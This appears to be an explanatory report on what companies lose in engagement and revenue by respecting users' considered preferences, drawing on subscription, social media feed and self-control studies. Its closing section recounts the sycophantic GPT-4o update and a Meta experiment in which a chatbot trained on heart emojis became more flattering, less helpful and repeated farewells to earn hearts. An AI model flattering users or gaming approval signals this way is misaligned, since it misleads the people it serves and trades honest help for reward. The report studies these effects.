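The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one more than doubled acceptance without provoking a comparable backlash. A company that worries about its reputation might therefore choose mild pressure. Mild pressure also worked better on less educated participants, so less educated customers would be more likely to end up paying.

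These percentages measure sign-ups in a survey where nobody had to pay. They can't be read as lost revenue, because people pushed into a plan might cancel it, ask for a refund or avoid the company afterwards. The newspaper experiment shows how much a large early difference can shrink over 20 months.

### Why money gives clearer answers

When the outcome is a payment, researchers can measure revenue directly instead of estimating what an extra minute of attention is worth to the company. They can also say more easily what customers want on reflection. It is hard to think of a good reason for wanting to learn a ticket's price late, or for paying €34.99 a month for a newspaper one never opens, whereas Sugden's cafeteria customer may have good reasons for eating cake.

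StubHub could also change how it displayed the fee without changing the ticket. A company that makes a chatbot less flattering changes the product itself, and some users may dislike the new answers for other reasons, such as a colder tone or less useful content.

Even so, the measured penalties include some sales that customers would defend. Automatic renewal saves trouble for people who want to keep a service, and some StubHub customers who would have left on seeing the full price may have been glad they went to the concert.

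### What carries over to AI subscriptions

None of these experiments involved an AI product, and the card data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. But many AI companies sell assistants and companions as monthly subscriptions that renew automatically, and there is little reason to think people remember to cancel them more reliably than they do other services.

An AI company may have a stronger incentive than other companies not to remind customers about forgotten subscriptions. A subscriber who has forgotten her chatbot pays the full fee and uses no computing power, so she can be more profitable than one who talks to it every day. The company can also see from its logs that she has stopped using it. Einav and colleagues suggest that regulators could require active renewal only for dormant accounts, which would spare regular users the interruption. An AI company could test this on a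 random group of dormant subscribers to measure how much revenue it would lose. It would also need to track new sign-ups, since a reputation for fair billing might attract customers.

The newspaper's results on sign-ups may carry over less well. Its readers already knew the product from the free articles, so they learned little from the trial about whether it was worth paying for. Miller and colleagues warn that people could learn more from trials of new products that are hard to judge without access. If trying an advanced AI model convinces more people that they want it, the company loses more when its contract scares them away from the trial. A company with a generous free version is closer to the newspaper's position.

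None of this shows how much money a company would lose by making its chatbot honest. A company can decide whether its chatbot flatters users separately from whether it profits from subscriptions they have forgotten.

But forgotten subscriptions make the cost of either choice harder to see. Suppose a change to a chatbot makes some subscribers stop wanting it, and each month they have an 18% chance of noticing that they are still paying, which was the average in the card study. After one month, 82% of them would still be subscribed, and after three months 55% would be. A three-month test based on subscription revenue would miss more than half of the eventual cancellations, whether the users disliked flattery or bluntness. Their use of the chatbot would fall sooner than their payments.

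## Ranking social media feeds by what users say they value

Most people pay nothing for social media, so a company that respects their considered wishes risks losing their attention, which it sells to advertisers. That attention depends heavily on how the company ranks the feed. Companies and outside researchers have tested many rankings that rely less on what people click. Hiding toxic posts cut time on Facebook by 9% in one experiment, but rankings meant to calm political hostility slightly increased time on X (formerly Twitter) in another.

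### How a platform ranks a feed

When a user opens Facebook, the system gathers the posts she could see. Meta, which owns Facebook, says most people have more posts than they could browse in one session, so the order matters. Models then predict how likely she is to react to each post in various ways. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm made ten such predictions, according to Milli and colleagues, including whether she would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. For each post, the platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds them up, then puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

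In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. The table shows how likely a user is to react to each of three waiting posts, and how likely she is to say in a survey that it was worth her time. The new score adds the survey prediction with a weight of 1.

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Engagement score | Worth her time | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election quarrel | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.90 | 20% | 1.10 |
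| Friend's wedding | 30% | 6% | 0% | 0.60 | 70% | 1.30 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 12% | 2% | 3% | 0.52 | 80% | 1.32 |

The survey term reverses the order, so the repair guide comes first and the quarrel last. With a weight of 0.5, the original order would have remained, because the quarrel would still score 1.00 and the other two 0.95 and 0.92.

The company's loss depends on how far she scrolls. If she looks at only one post, the engagement score of what she sees falls from 0.90 to 0.52, or 42%. If she looks at two, it falls by 25%, and if she looks at all three, it doesn't fall. A real feed has far more candidate posts than anyone will reach, so the company usually still loses some engagement.

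The example also assumes that the company can predict survey answers well. Real predictions can correlate with the answers at only about 0.2, so a model that avoids extreme predictions might rate the three posts at 50%, 58% and 60%. The quarrel would stay on top until the company raised the weight of the survey term to nearly 4. With a weight that large, prediction errors would also move many other posts up or down. Part of any measured penalty may therefore come from poor predictions, and better models could reduce it.

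No large platform ranks purely by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that the full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms, and that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Most experiments therefore start from a feed that is already a compromise, and measure what the company loses by going further.

### Switching the ranking off

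The most common alternative to the engagement-based feed is a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues collected the results of four tests, in which the chronological feeds still had some filters for quality and variety.

| Platform | Length of test | Change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, reported in 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time, and still falling at the end |
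| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

A company can lose even more by switching to a random feed. Kalra (2025) ran an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian app similar to TikTok, replacing the ranked feed with random posts for some of them. Those users saw 27% less toxic content but used the app 35% less.

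A more recent experiment on X found a much smaller effect. Gauthier and colleagues randomly gave active users either the platform's feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that the effect on engagement was small and not statistically significant. The paper also simulates a chronological feed and finds fewer retweets on average, but more engagement in about a third of the months.

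These figures show how much a platform gains from ranking, which is different from the performance penalty. A chronological feed ignores everything the company knows about its users, including what they would value on reflection. It also gives them less protection against bad content. In the 2020 tests, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Few users would choose such a feed after thinking about it, so the 20% drop in time spent on Facebook is weak evidence of how much time the platform would lose by honouring their wishes.

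### What Twitter users thought of the algorithm's choices

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants went through all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see more like it.

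Users rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher, a very small difference, but rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, though also slightly happier.

In Twitter's own long-running test, people with the chronological feed saw 38% fewer posts a day, which means people with the ranked feed saw about 60% more. Together with the ratings, this suggests that the algorithm greatly increased the number of posts people saw while barely improving the posts in their own judgement. But the two studies covered different users and periods. Small improvements to each tweet might also make a whole visit feel much more worthwhile, which ratings of single tweets would not capture.

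The researchers then built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person had rated highest. It contained less anger and less hostility between political camps than the engagement-based feed. However, almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People may therefore want, on reflection, a more comfortable feed rather than a fairer one. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

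Nobody scrolled through the third feed on Twitter, and each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the algorithm. With the whole site to choose from, Twitter might have found posts that users both valued and engaged with.

### Two changes that Facebook measured itself

Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that they were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. It then trained a model to predict these answers and, in a test on its live feed, lowered the ranking of posts the model predicted users would call bad. Users saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often.

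Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* on the internal summary of the experiments, which staff had posted that November. According to the summary, the fall in sessions "motivated us to try a different approach". In a second test, the team demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. More of the objectionable posts stayed in users' feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version. A company spokesman said that Facebook never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

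The article gives neither the size of the drop nor the length of the tests, so nobody can calculate the loss from it. It does show why the changes companies launch tend to seem harmless to the business. Facebook tested two versions and launched the weaker one, which didn't cause the drop that the stronger one did. A researcher who studied only the launched version would conclude that a company loses nothing by following users' answers.

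The survey may also not have measured what users wanted for themselves. Someone may think a post is bad for the world and still want to know about it. Cunningham and colleagues note former employees' claim that Facebook chose this question because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. The test may have measured what Facebook loses by showing less misinformation as much as what it loses by respecting users' preferences.

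All the figures on the effects of the late-2017 changes come from Facebook. In its results for the last quarter of that year, Facebook (2018) said that it had begun showing fewer viral videos and that its changes had reduced time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That is about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, put the reduction at about 5% on a call with investors on 31 January 2018 (Fox Business, *Facebook Inc. (FB) Q4 2017 Earnings Conference Call Transcript*, 2018). The finance chief, David Wehner, added that the changes had contributed to a fall of 700,000 in daily active users in the United States and Canada since the previous quarter.

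Zuckerberg said the company made the changes because research linked wellbeing more to contact with friends than to passive viewing, and because users said they wanted Facebook for personal connections. He expected time spent to fall further after another update, announced in January 2018, which favoured posts from friends, family and groups over videos and news.

Facebook lost about 5% of the time users spent on it over one quarter, if its estimate is right. The company did not explain on the call how it had made the estimate. It was under heavy criticism at the time over false news and foreign interference, and Zuckerberg presented the lost hours as proof of how seriously he took the problem, so he had little reason to understate the figure.

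The effect on revenue is much less clear. Facebook's revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier, with the average price of an advert up 43% and the number of adverts shown up 4%. Revenue might have grown even faster without the changes. But advertisers pay for results as well as for the time users spend. Zuckerberg argued that people will put up with adverts to see something they care about, but are more likely to skip past them when they stumble on a viral video. If he was right, the lost hours would have brought in less advertising revenue than the average hour.

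The benefits to users were also modest. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test from 2018 in which the new emphasis on social interaction raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing compared with a group that had gone six months without the change. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, because people comment on and share things that make them angry as well as things they value.

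### Losses that turn into gains

An early loss can turn into a gain, as it did in Facebook's year-long test of sending fewer notifications. Smashing Magazine's *Design Guidelines For Better Notifications UX* (2025) reports that users were also more satisfied. Neither this article nor the account from Smart Interface Design Patterns, a design course, gives percentages, so they are evidence of a gain after a year but not of its size.

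A likely explanation is that each trivial notification makes the next one less effective. A user who opens the app three times for nothing may start ignoring the alerts or turn them off, and the company then can't reach her when a friend writes. A short test records the immediate visits from extra notifications but ends too soon to measure how much less users respond to later ones.

Instagram found that some of its notifications did not lead to extra visits. Its old system chose notifications that people were likely to click, but a user who opens the app every evening will click on many of them and would have visited anyway. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates whether a notification causes a visit that would not otherwise happen. Meta reports that with this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

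The evidence on the feed itself is similar but less complete. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back, and that giving weight to the quality of posts often keeps more of them in the long run. Quality and engagement conflict in the short run because lower-quality posts often attract more engagement. Many of the platform experts reported this pattern and found it strongest for political and health content and for posts that spread through sharing. The best public evidence that quality improves retention comes from YouTube and Facebook. YouTube's demotion of "trashy" videos had raised watch time after three months, and users in Facebook's test of a feed ranked with fewer quality terms were less active after two years.

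In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began to include how long people watched. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Watch time is still a measure of engagement, so a company can sometimes get closer to what users value by choosing a better behavioural signal. The experts generally found that signals which take more effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, are better predictors of whether a user will stay than quick ones such as a like. The thumbs-up ratings that AI companies use to train chatbots are also quick to give, so they might have the same weakness.

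The case for surveys is weaker. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but other surveys did not. The researchers knew of no clear public evidence. Their more confident claim about quality is based largely on the experience of current and former platform staff, who have seen experiments that outsiders haven't but may remember the successes best. A company may also value quality for reasons that have little to do with users, such as satisfying advertisers and regulators.

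A 2022 Facebook test suggests that even sparse feedback can bring a feed closer to what people say they want. Users give negative feedback, such as by clicking the cross in the corner of a post, only about 0.5% as often as they give positive reactions. When Facebook used those clicks to predict what each person would dislike, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8–10% less common.

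### Hiding toxic posts

Outside researchers can't change a platform's ranking, but they can change what a user's browser displays. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. It then began hiding toxic text from a random group, who weren't told. It hid any post, comment or reply that a model predicted at least three in ten readers would find toxic. This removed 7% of what the group would have seen over the next six weeks and cut the average toxicity by 73%.

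They spent 1.3 minutes (9.2%) less per day on Facebook. They also saw 27% fewer adverts on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimate that the two platforms lost about $440 in total at the advertising prices of the time. On Facebook, adverts seen fell by about three times as much as time spent, so it is risky to treat lost time as lost revenue, although both figures are uncertain in a sample this small.

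Platforms might recover some of the money if advertisers would pay more to appear on a calmer site. The researchers know of no causal evidence on this and doubt the effect would be large. The average price of advertising on Twitter fell from $1.75 per thousand views in 2022, when Elon Musk's takeover alarmed many advertisers, to $0.68 in 2023, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

A loss of engagement counts towards the performance penalty only if users would rather not have seen the hidden posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, even though they earned nothing for it. The researchers then asked how much money people would want for reading more posts of the same kind.

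The answers depended on the kind of toxicity. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they clicked on something they would have preferred to avoid. They wanted about the same amount to read a post with swearing as a clean one, and they found the post with swearing more entertaining. The extension hid both kinds, but a feed that followed users' reflective preferences would have kept some of the swearing, so it would probably have lost less than 9.2% of their time.

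### Rankings designed to reduce political hostility

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on a larger scale. Between September 2024 and February 2025, they changed the feeds of American users of Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people in the final sample. Some kept the normal feed, and the others got one of five alternatives, three of which the team had chosen through a competition among researchers:

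- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved insults and moral outrage down.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones in which people took positions unusual for their party.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
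- **Add News** inserted articles from credible news organisations on topics that matched the user's interests.

Averaged over all five, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. Hostility towards the other party fell slightly, as the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

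The researchers chose the rankings for their effect on society, not to match what each user wanted, so the gain on X doesn't count as a negative performance penalty. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts and may have pushed out posts that users valued. The version that moved toxic posts down did not significantly worsen users' experience, so it is probably the closest of the five to a reflective ranking. It also appeared to reduce time on Facebook and increase it on X.

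Some of the extra time on X may have come from the other two sites. The extension changed all three at once, and a user who found Facebook less interesting might have gone to X instead. The extension couldn't alter feeds in mobile apps, where most people do most of their scrolling. A platform that changed its feed everywhere could see a larger effect in either direction.

### Why some tests show a cost and others a gain

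Part of the explanation is how well a company has already tuned its feed. If Facebook's ranking already keeps people on the site for nearly as long as any ranking could, almost any change will reduce the time they spend there. A change made for other reasons may still increase time spent on X if its ranking falls well short of that maximum. Stray and colleagues draw this conclusion from their split result, and warn against assuming that every platform has already found the best available trade-off between its business and society.

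A company may also have optimized its feed for engagement over too short a period. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks. Years of such decisions leave few easy ways to raise engagement within two weeks, but may leave many ways to raise it within a year. This would explain why cutting notifications and demoting clickbait appeared to reduce engagement at first but increased it later.

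Some losses last, though. Twitter users with a chronological feed still saw fewer posts years later, and time on Facebook was lower in the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues. Whether a loss lasts depends on whether the removed feature had been wearing out users' goodwill. Users who get fewer pointless alerts can learn to trust the remaining ones, but they learn nothing comparable from losing a useful ranking, so they have no reason to come back. Removing toxic posts could raise or lower use, since these posts make some users curious and drive others off, and six weeks is probably too short to tell which effect is larger.

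How much a company loses also depends on what replaces the posts it removes. The extension that hid toxic posts took content away, and the platforms' algorithms did not respond by choosing better replacements. A company that changed its own ranking could retrain it to find posts that were both civil and interesting, and might lose less. Showing people less of something they engage with need not reduce their time on the site. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point to an earlier Facebook experiment in which users saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources and stayed just as long.

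Finally, an experiment changes only a few people's feeds. Users whose feeds hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If those sites had become less toxic too, users might have spent some of that time on the original platform instead. The users' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so a platform that hid toxic posts from everyone would have fewer of them to hide. That could deepen the platform's loss by removing more of what provokes people to click, or reduce it if people wrote better posts instead. No experiment on individual users can show which would happen.

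## Social media use that people wish they could cut

Another possible performance penalty is the time people would no longer spend on the same apps if they could stick to their own plans. Allcott and colleagues estimate that American adults would then spend 31% less time on six of the most tempting apps on their phones. Only about half of that figure comes directly from their experiment, and the rest depends on a model of habit.

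### A limit and a payment

The economists recruited participants in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use. The 1,933 people in the final sample installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The average participant spent 153 minutes a day on these, a little under half of total screen time.

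A random 60% of participants could use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each app, starting the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then give themselves more time immediately, others had to wait up to 20 minutes, and one group could not extend their limits.

Nobody earned anything for setting a limit, but 89% set at least one that was stricter than their earlier use. Across all apps, the limits would have cut an average of 53 minutes from a typical earlier day. Use of the six apps fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people extended their limits.

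Separately, the economists offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and in the three weeks after that, for 12 minutes a day less.

People were only partly aware of the problem. Participants with neither the limits nor the payment repeatedly underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though they had just been shown their recent use of the apps in the surveys. Both the limits and the payment reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended. The payment also improved concentration, but neither the payment nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction,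 anxiety or depression.

### How the model separates habit from temptation

Someone who opens Instagram every evening may do so out of habit, because using it yesterday makes her want it more today. Or she may have a self-control problem, meaning that she uses it more than she would have chosen in advance, but her usage data would look the same either way.

The payment reveals habit. Once it ends, both groups have the same apps and the same reasons to open them, so any remaining difference must come from their having used the apps less in the previous weeks. The limits reveal temptation, because people set them a day ahead, when the next video isn't yet in front of them. The economists combine the two results in four steps:

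1. **Sensitivity to price.** A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day. If people respond in proportion, cutting a full hour would take $2.68.
2. **Temptation.** In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of $1.09 an hour would have had the same effect (2.68 × 24.3/60), so the model treats people as overvaluing each hour by $1.09 when they pick up the phone.
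3. **Habit.** The payment's effect faded from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. This implies that an extra minute a day for three weeks adds 0.34 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 0.10 over the three after that. If someone keeps up the extra minute indefinitely, these effects add up to about 0.49 minutes.
4. **Amplification.** The extra 0.49 minutes also feed the habit, adding another 0.24, and so on. One minute of temptation therefore leads to 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes of use. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes a day, which is 31% of 153.

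Without the fourth step, the result would be 16%. The amplification is also the least certain part. If it worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have become less motivated to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

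Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The second step assumes that the limits removed all temptation, but many people could extend them. Most of the economists' alternative calculations gave a larger figure, and so did adjusting the sample to more closely resemble American adults.

Individual users also differ widely from the average. In their 2026 policy paper, Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. If a company helped people stick to their plans, much of the usage it lost would therefore come from a minority of its users.

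### Why the penalty is probably smaller than 31%

The performance penalty compares two versions of a product, whereas the 31% compares people's actual use with what it would be if they never gave in to temptation. No redesign could bring that about, because someone putting off her tax return would still find the feed tempting even if the company removed autoplay. For most realistic changes to an app, 31% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the time lost than as an estimate of it.

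A company might also regain some of the time it loses, as Facebook did in its year-long test of sending fewer notifications. The model of digital addiction doesn't include this recovery, because it leaves out any goodwill a company might earn by making its product easier to put down.

Even so, the true figure could be higher than 31%. When one person uses social media less, her friends have less to read and fewer reasons to visit, and the model doesn't count this. The study also included no one under 18 and took place before short videos spread across most platforms. An individual company can also lose time that users move to other apps. Participants with limits spent 12 more minutes a day on other phone apps, roughly half of the time they cut from the six apps, and they were less likely to have set limits on those other apps.

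Lost revenue is even harder to estimate, because the experiment measured minutes of use but not adverts. It does show that people place little value on much of this time, since they cut their use by 39% when paid $2.50 for each hour they gave up.

The economists estimated the harm from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would give up, on average, to keep the limits for that long. That is about 54 cents per hour of overuse. Across all American social media users, the harm came to about $19 billion a year, compared with Facebook's worldwide profit of $29 billion in 2020. But 54 cents an hour gives an individual little reason to look for a less tempting platform. Before the study, only 5% of the sample used an app to limit their phone use. A company that helped its users cut back might therefore lose some of their time without attracting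 many new users.

To measure what it loses by refusing to exploit users, a company would need to separate features that people enjoy from features that weaken their self-control. Allcott and colleagues propose asking what users would choose in advance, because a good feature makes people want to allow themselves more time in future, while an addictive one makes them want to restrict it. A platform could ask randomly chosen users on Sunday whether they want autoplay for the coming week, apply their choice, and compare their use with that of people who weren't asked.

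### When people would rather leave together

A student with perfect self-control may still use an app that she wishes did not exist. If everyone she knows arranges parties on Instagram, leaving would mean missing the parties. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and measured it among American college students in summer 2023.

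The main samples included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The economists asked them how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. The economists then described a possible mass deactivation, which would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up. Participants put a price on leaving if all the other participating students had also been offered money to leave. They then put a price on a deal in which all of them left together. The economists told participants that their answers could determine real payments.

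| What the user was pricing | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Leaving when the others had also been offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

A positive figure is how much the average user wanted to be paid, and a negative figure is how much she would have paid. The average TikTok user wanted $55 to leave by herself but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave.

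Both can be true. The average user is $24 worse off on a campus with TikTok than on one without it. If she alone quit, she would lose another $55, leaving her $79 worse off. Using the app is therefore her best choice, but only because others use it. An economist who looked only at her choice would conclude that TikTok gives her $55 of benefit over four weeks. That figure compares using TikTok with being left out, so it overstates how much better off TikTok makes her.

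60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus. The median Instagram user put a small positive value on it, so the average of −$6 does not describe a typical user. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) also report answers to a simpler question, whether people would prefer a world without the platform. 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. By both measures, many users would rather the platforms didn't exist, but the measures differ on which platform traps more of them.

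A general dislike of technology does not seem to explain the results. When the economists ran the same experiment with map apps, users put a large positive value on having them, and only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them. Among people who used a social media platform but wished it did not exist, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying. It was the main motive for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok.

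The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. The mass deactivation never took place, because the economists did not recruit enough students at any university. Participants had thought it fairly likely (about 45% for Instagram), and those who thought it more likely valued the platforms even less. But only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation. The experiment probably exaggerates how many students feel trapped, because 39% of the Instagram users who refused preferred a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed.

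A user in such a trap isn't making a mistake, so her use doesn't count as exploitation for the purposes of the performance penalty. A time limit wouldn't help her much, because she wants to keep using the app for as long as her friends do. A company could fully satisfy her wish only by shutting down, but it can choose whether to make life worse for people who stay away. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles that mark messages between iPhone owners and people with other phones. The bubbles may increase Apple's sales by making it embarrassing not to have an iPhone.

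An ordinary A/B test would understate what a company loses by dropping such a feature. Users who get the new version still have friends on the old one, so they still worry about being left out. If everyone got the new version, that worry would ease and use could fall further. Each departure would also make the platform less useful to those who remained. In the experiment, users valued TikTok 29% less and Instagram 21% less when the economists had asked the other participants to leave too.

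### What TikTok and Meta expected to lose

Platforms have tested protections for teenagers, and lawsuits have revealed some of the results. Much of this evidence reaches the public through plaintiffs, who choose which passages of a company's documents to quote.

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could carry on by entering a passcode. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in October 2024. NPR and Kentucky Public Radio, which read badly redacted parts of the complaint, reported that teenagers' average use fell in TikTok's tests from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. According to the complaint, a project manager wrote that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent", and TikTok planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and took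 outdated documents out of context, and said it had introduced its safeguards voluntarily.

If the figures are right, TikTok lost almost nothing by introducing the limit, but this doesn't show that teenagers were happy with 107 minutes. The adults who used Phone Dashboard cut their use by 16% with limits they had chosen themselves, which were often harder to override than TikTok's.

Instagram stood to lose more by making teenagers' accounts private by default, which would make it harder for strangers to contact them. A plaintiffs' brief that became public in November 2025 says the company's growth team estimated in 2020 that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. The brief says several other teams recommended the change but Meta did not make it that year. Instagram made new accounts private by default for under-16s in 2021 and extended the setting to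 teenagers generally in 2024. Meta says the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations and misinformed opinions, and that it has spent years making its products safer for teenagers.

As the plaintiffs describe it, the 1.5 million is a forecast, not an experimental result. Nobody can convert it to a percentage without knowing how many teenagers were then on Instagram. It counts towards the performance penalty only if teenagers would choose private accounts on reflection. This is harder to establish for teenagers than for adults because, as Allcott and colleagues note, teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them.

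### Verdicts and settlements

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. It was the first social media addiction case to reach trial, out of thousands. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta then appealed, disputing the finding that it designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their wellbeing.

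Several later cases ended in settlements. Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026) reports that a Florida teenager dropped his case against Meta in July, days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children to settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), though The Guardian's *Meta settles major US trial over teen social media addiction* (2026) gives the sum as "up to" $17 billion. The second trial brought by an individual plaintiff, against Meta and Snap, began in October. Meta settled with the teenager during the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

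None of these sums measures how much engagement came from exploitation. A jury decides whether a company was negligent and what harm it did, and a settlement also reflects the risk and cost of continuing a trial. But the sums change what a company stands to lose by keeping an exploitative feature. An A/B test of a limit for teenagers measures the minutes of use lost over the following weeks, but not the effect of any lawsuit that the limit might prevent years later.

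## The flattering GPT-4o update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Yet in tests before the release, users had preferred it and had come back to ChatGPT more often. OpenAI has never published how much more often they came back, or how much use it lost when it later made ChatGPT less flattering, so nobody outside the company can calculate the performance penalty.

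### How a thumbs-up becomes a training signal

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it writes answers to many prompts, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines scores for several qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

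Evidence of what users like comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and from side-by-side choices, in which ChatGPT shows two answers to the same question and the user picks one. Users rate only a small fraction of answers, so companies train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their reactions to the rest. For side-by-side choices, a common method gives each answer a score r such that

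chance that users prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of users prefer an answer that praises their business plan to one that points out its losses. The reward model then scores the praise about 0.4 higher. It also scores praise higher for the other 40%, unless something in their messages indicates their preference. A chatbot trained only on this score could praise nearly everyone's plan, unless the company limits how far training can change the chatbot.

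The scores for accuracy and other qualities normally limit this. But a modest change in how the scores are weighted can make training reward the flattering answer over the honest one, just as it can reverse the order of posts in a social media feed.

Meta tested different weights on user feedback in its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one answer in a thousand. They then compared a version of the chatbot that ignored hearts with two that rewarded them, one with a lower weight and one with a higher weight. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower-weight version received 9.7% more hearts and the higher-weight version 28% more. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. The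 chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

More approval does not necessarily mean more engagement, however. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the chatbot learnt to say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of the stronger version's answers, up from 0.7%, and in some conversations the chatbot repeated its farewells while the user was still typing. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. But this was only a correlation, in which a share of hearts 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of staying. The stronger version raised the share from 0.1% to 0.128%, which would improve the odds by about 0.02% if the relationship were causal.

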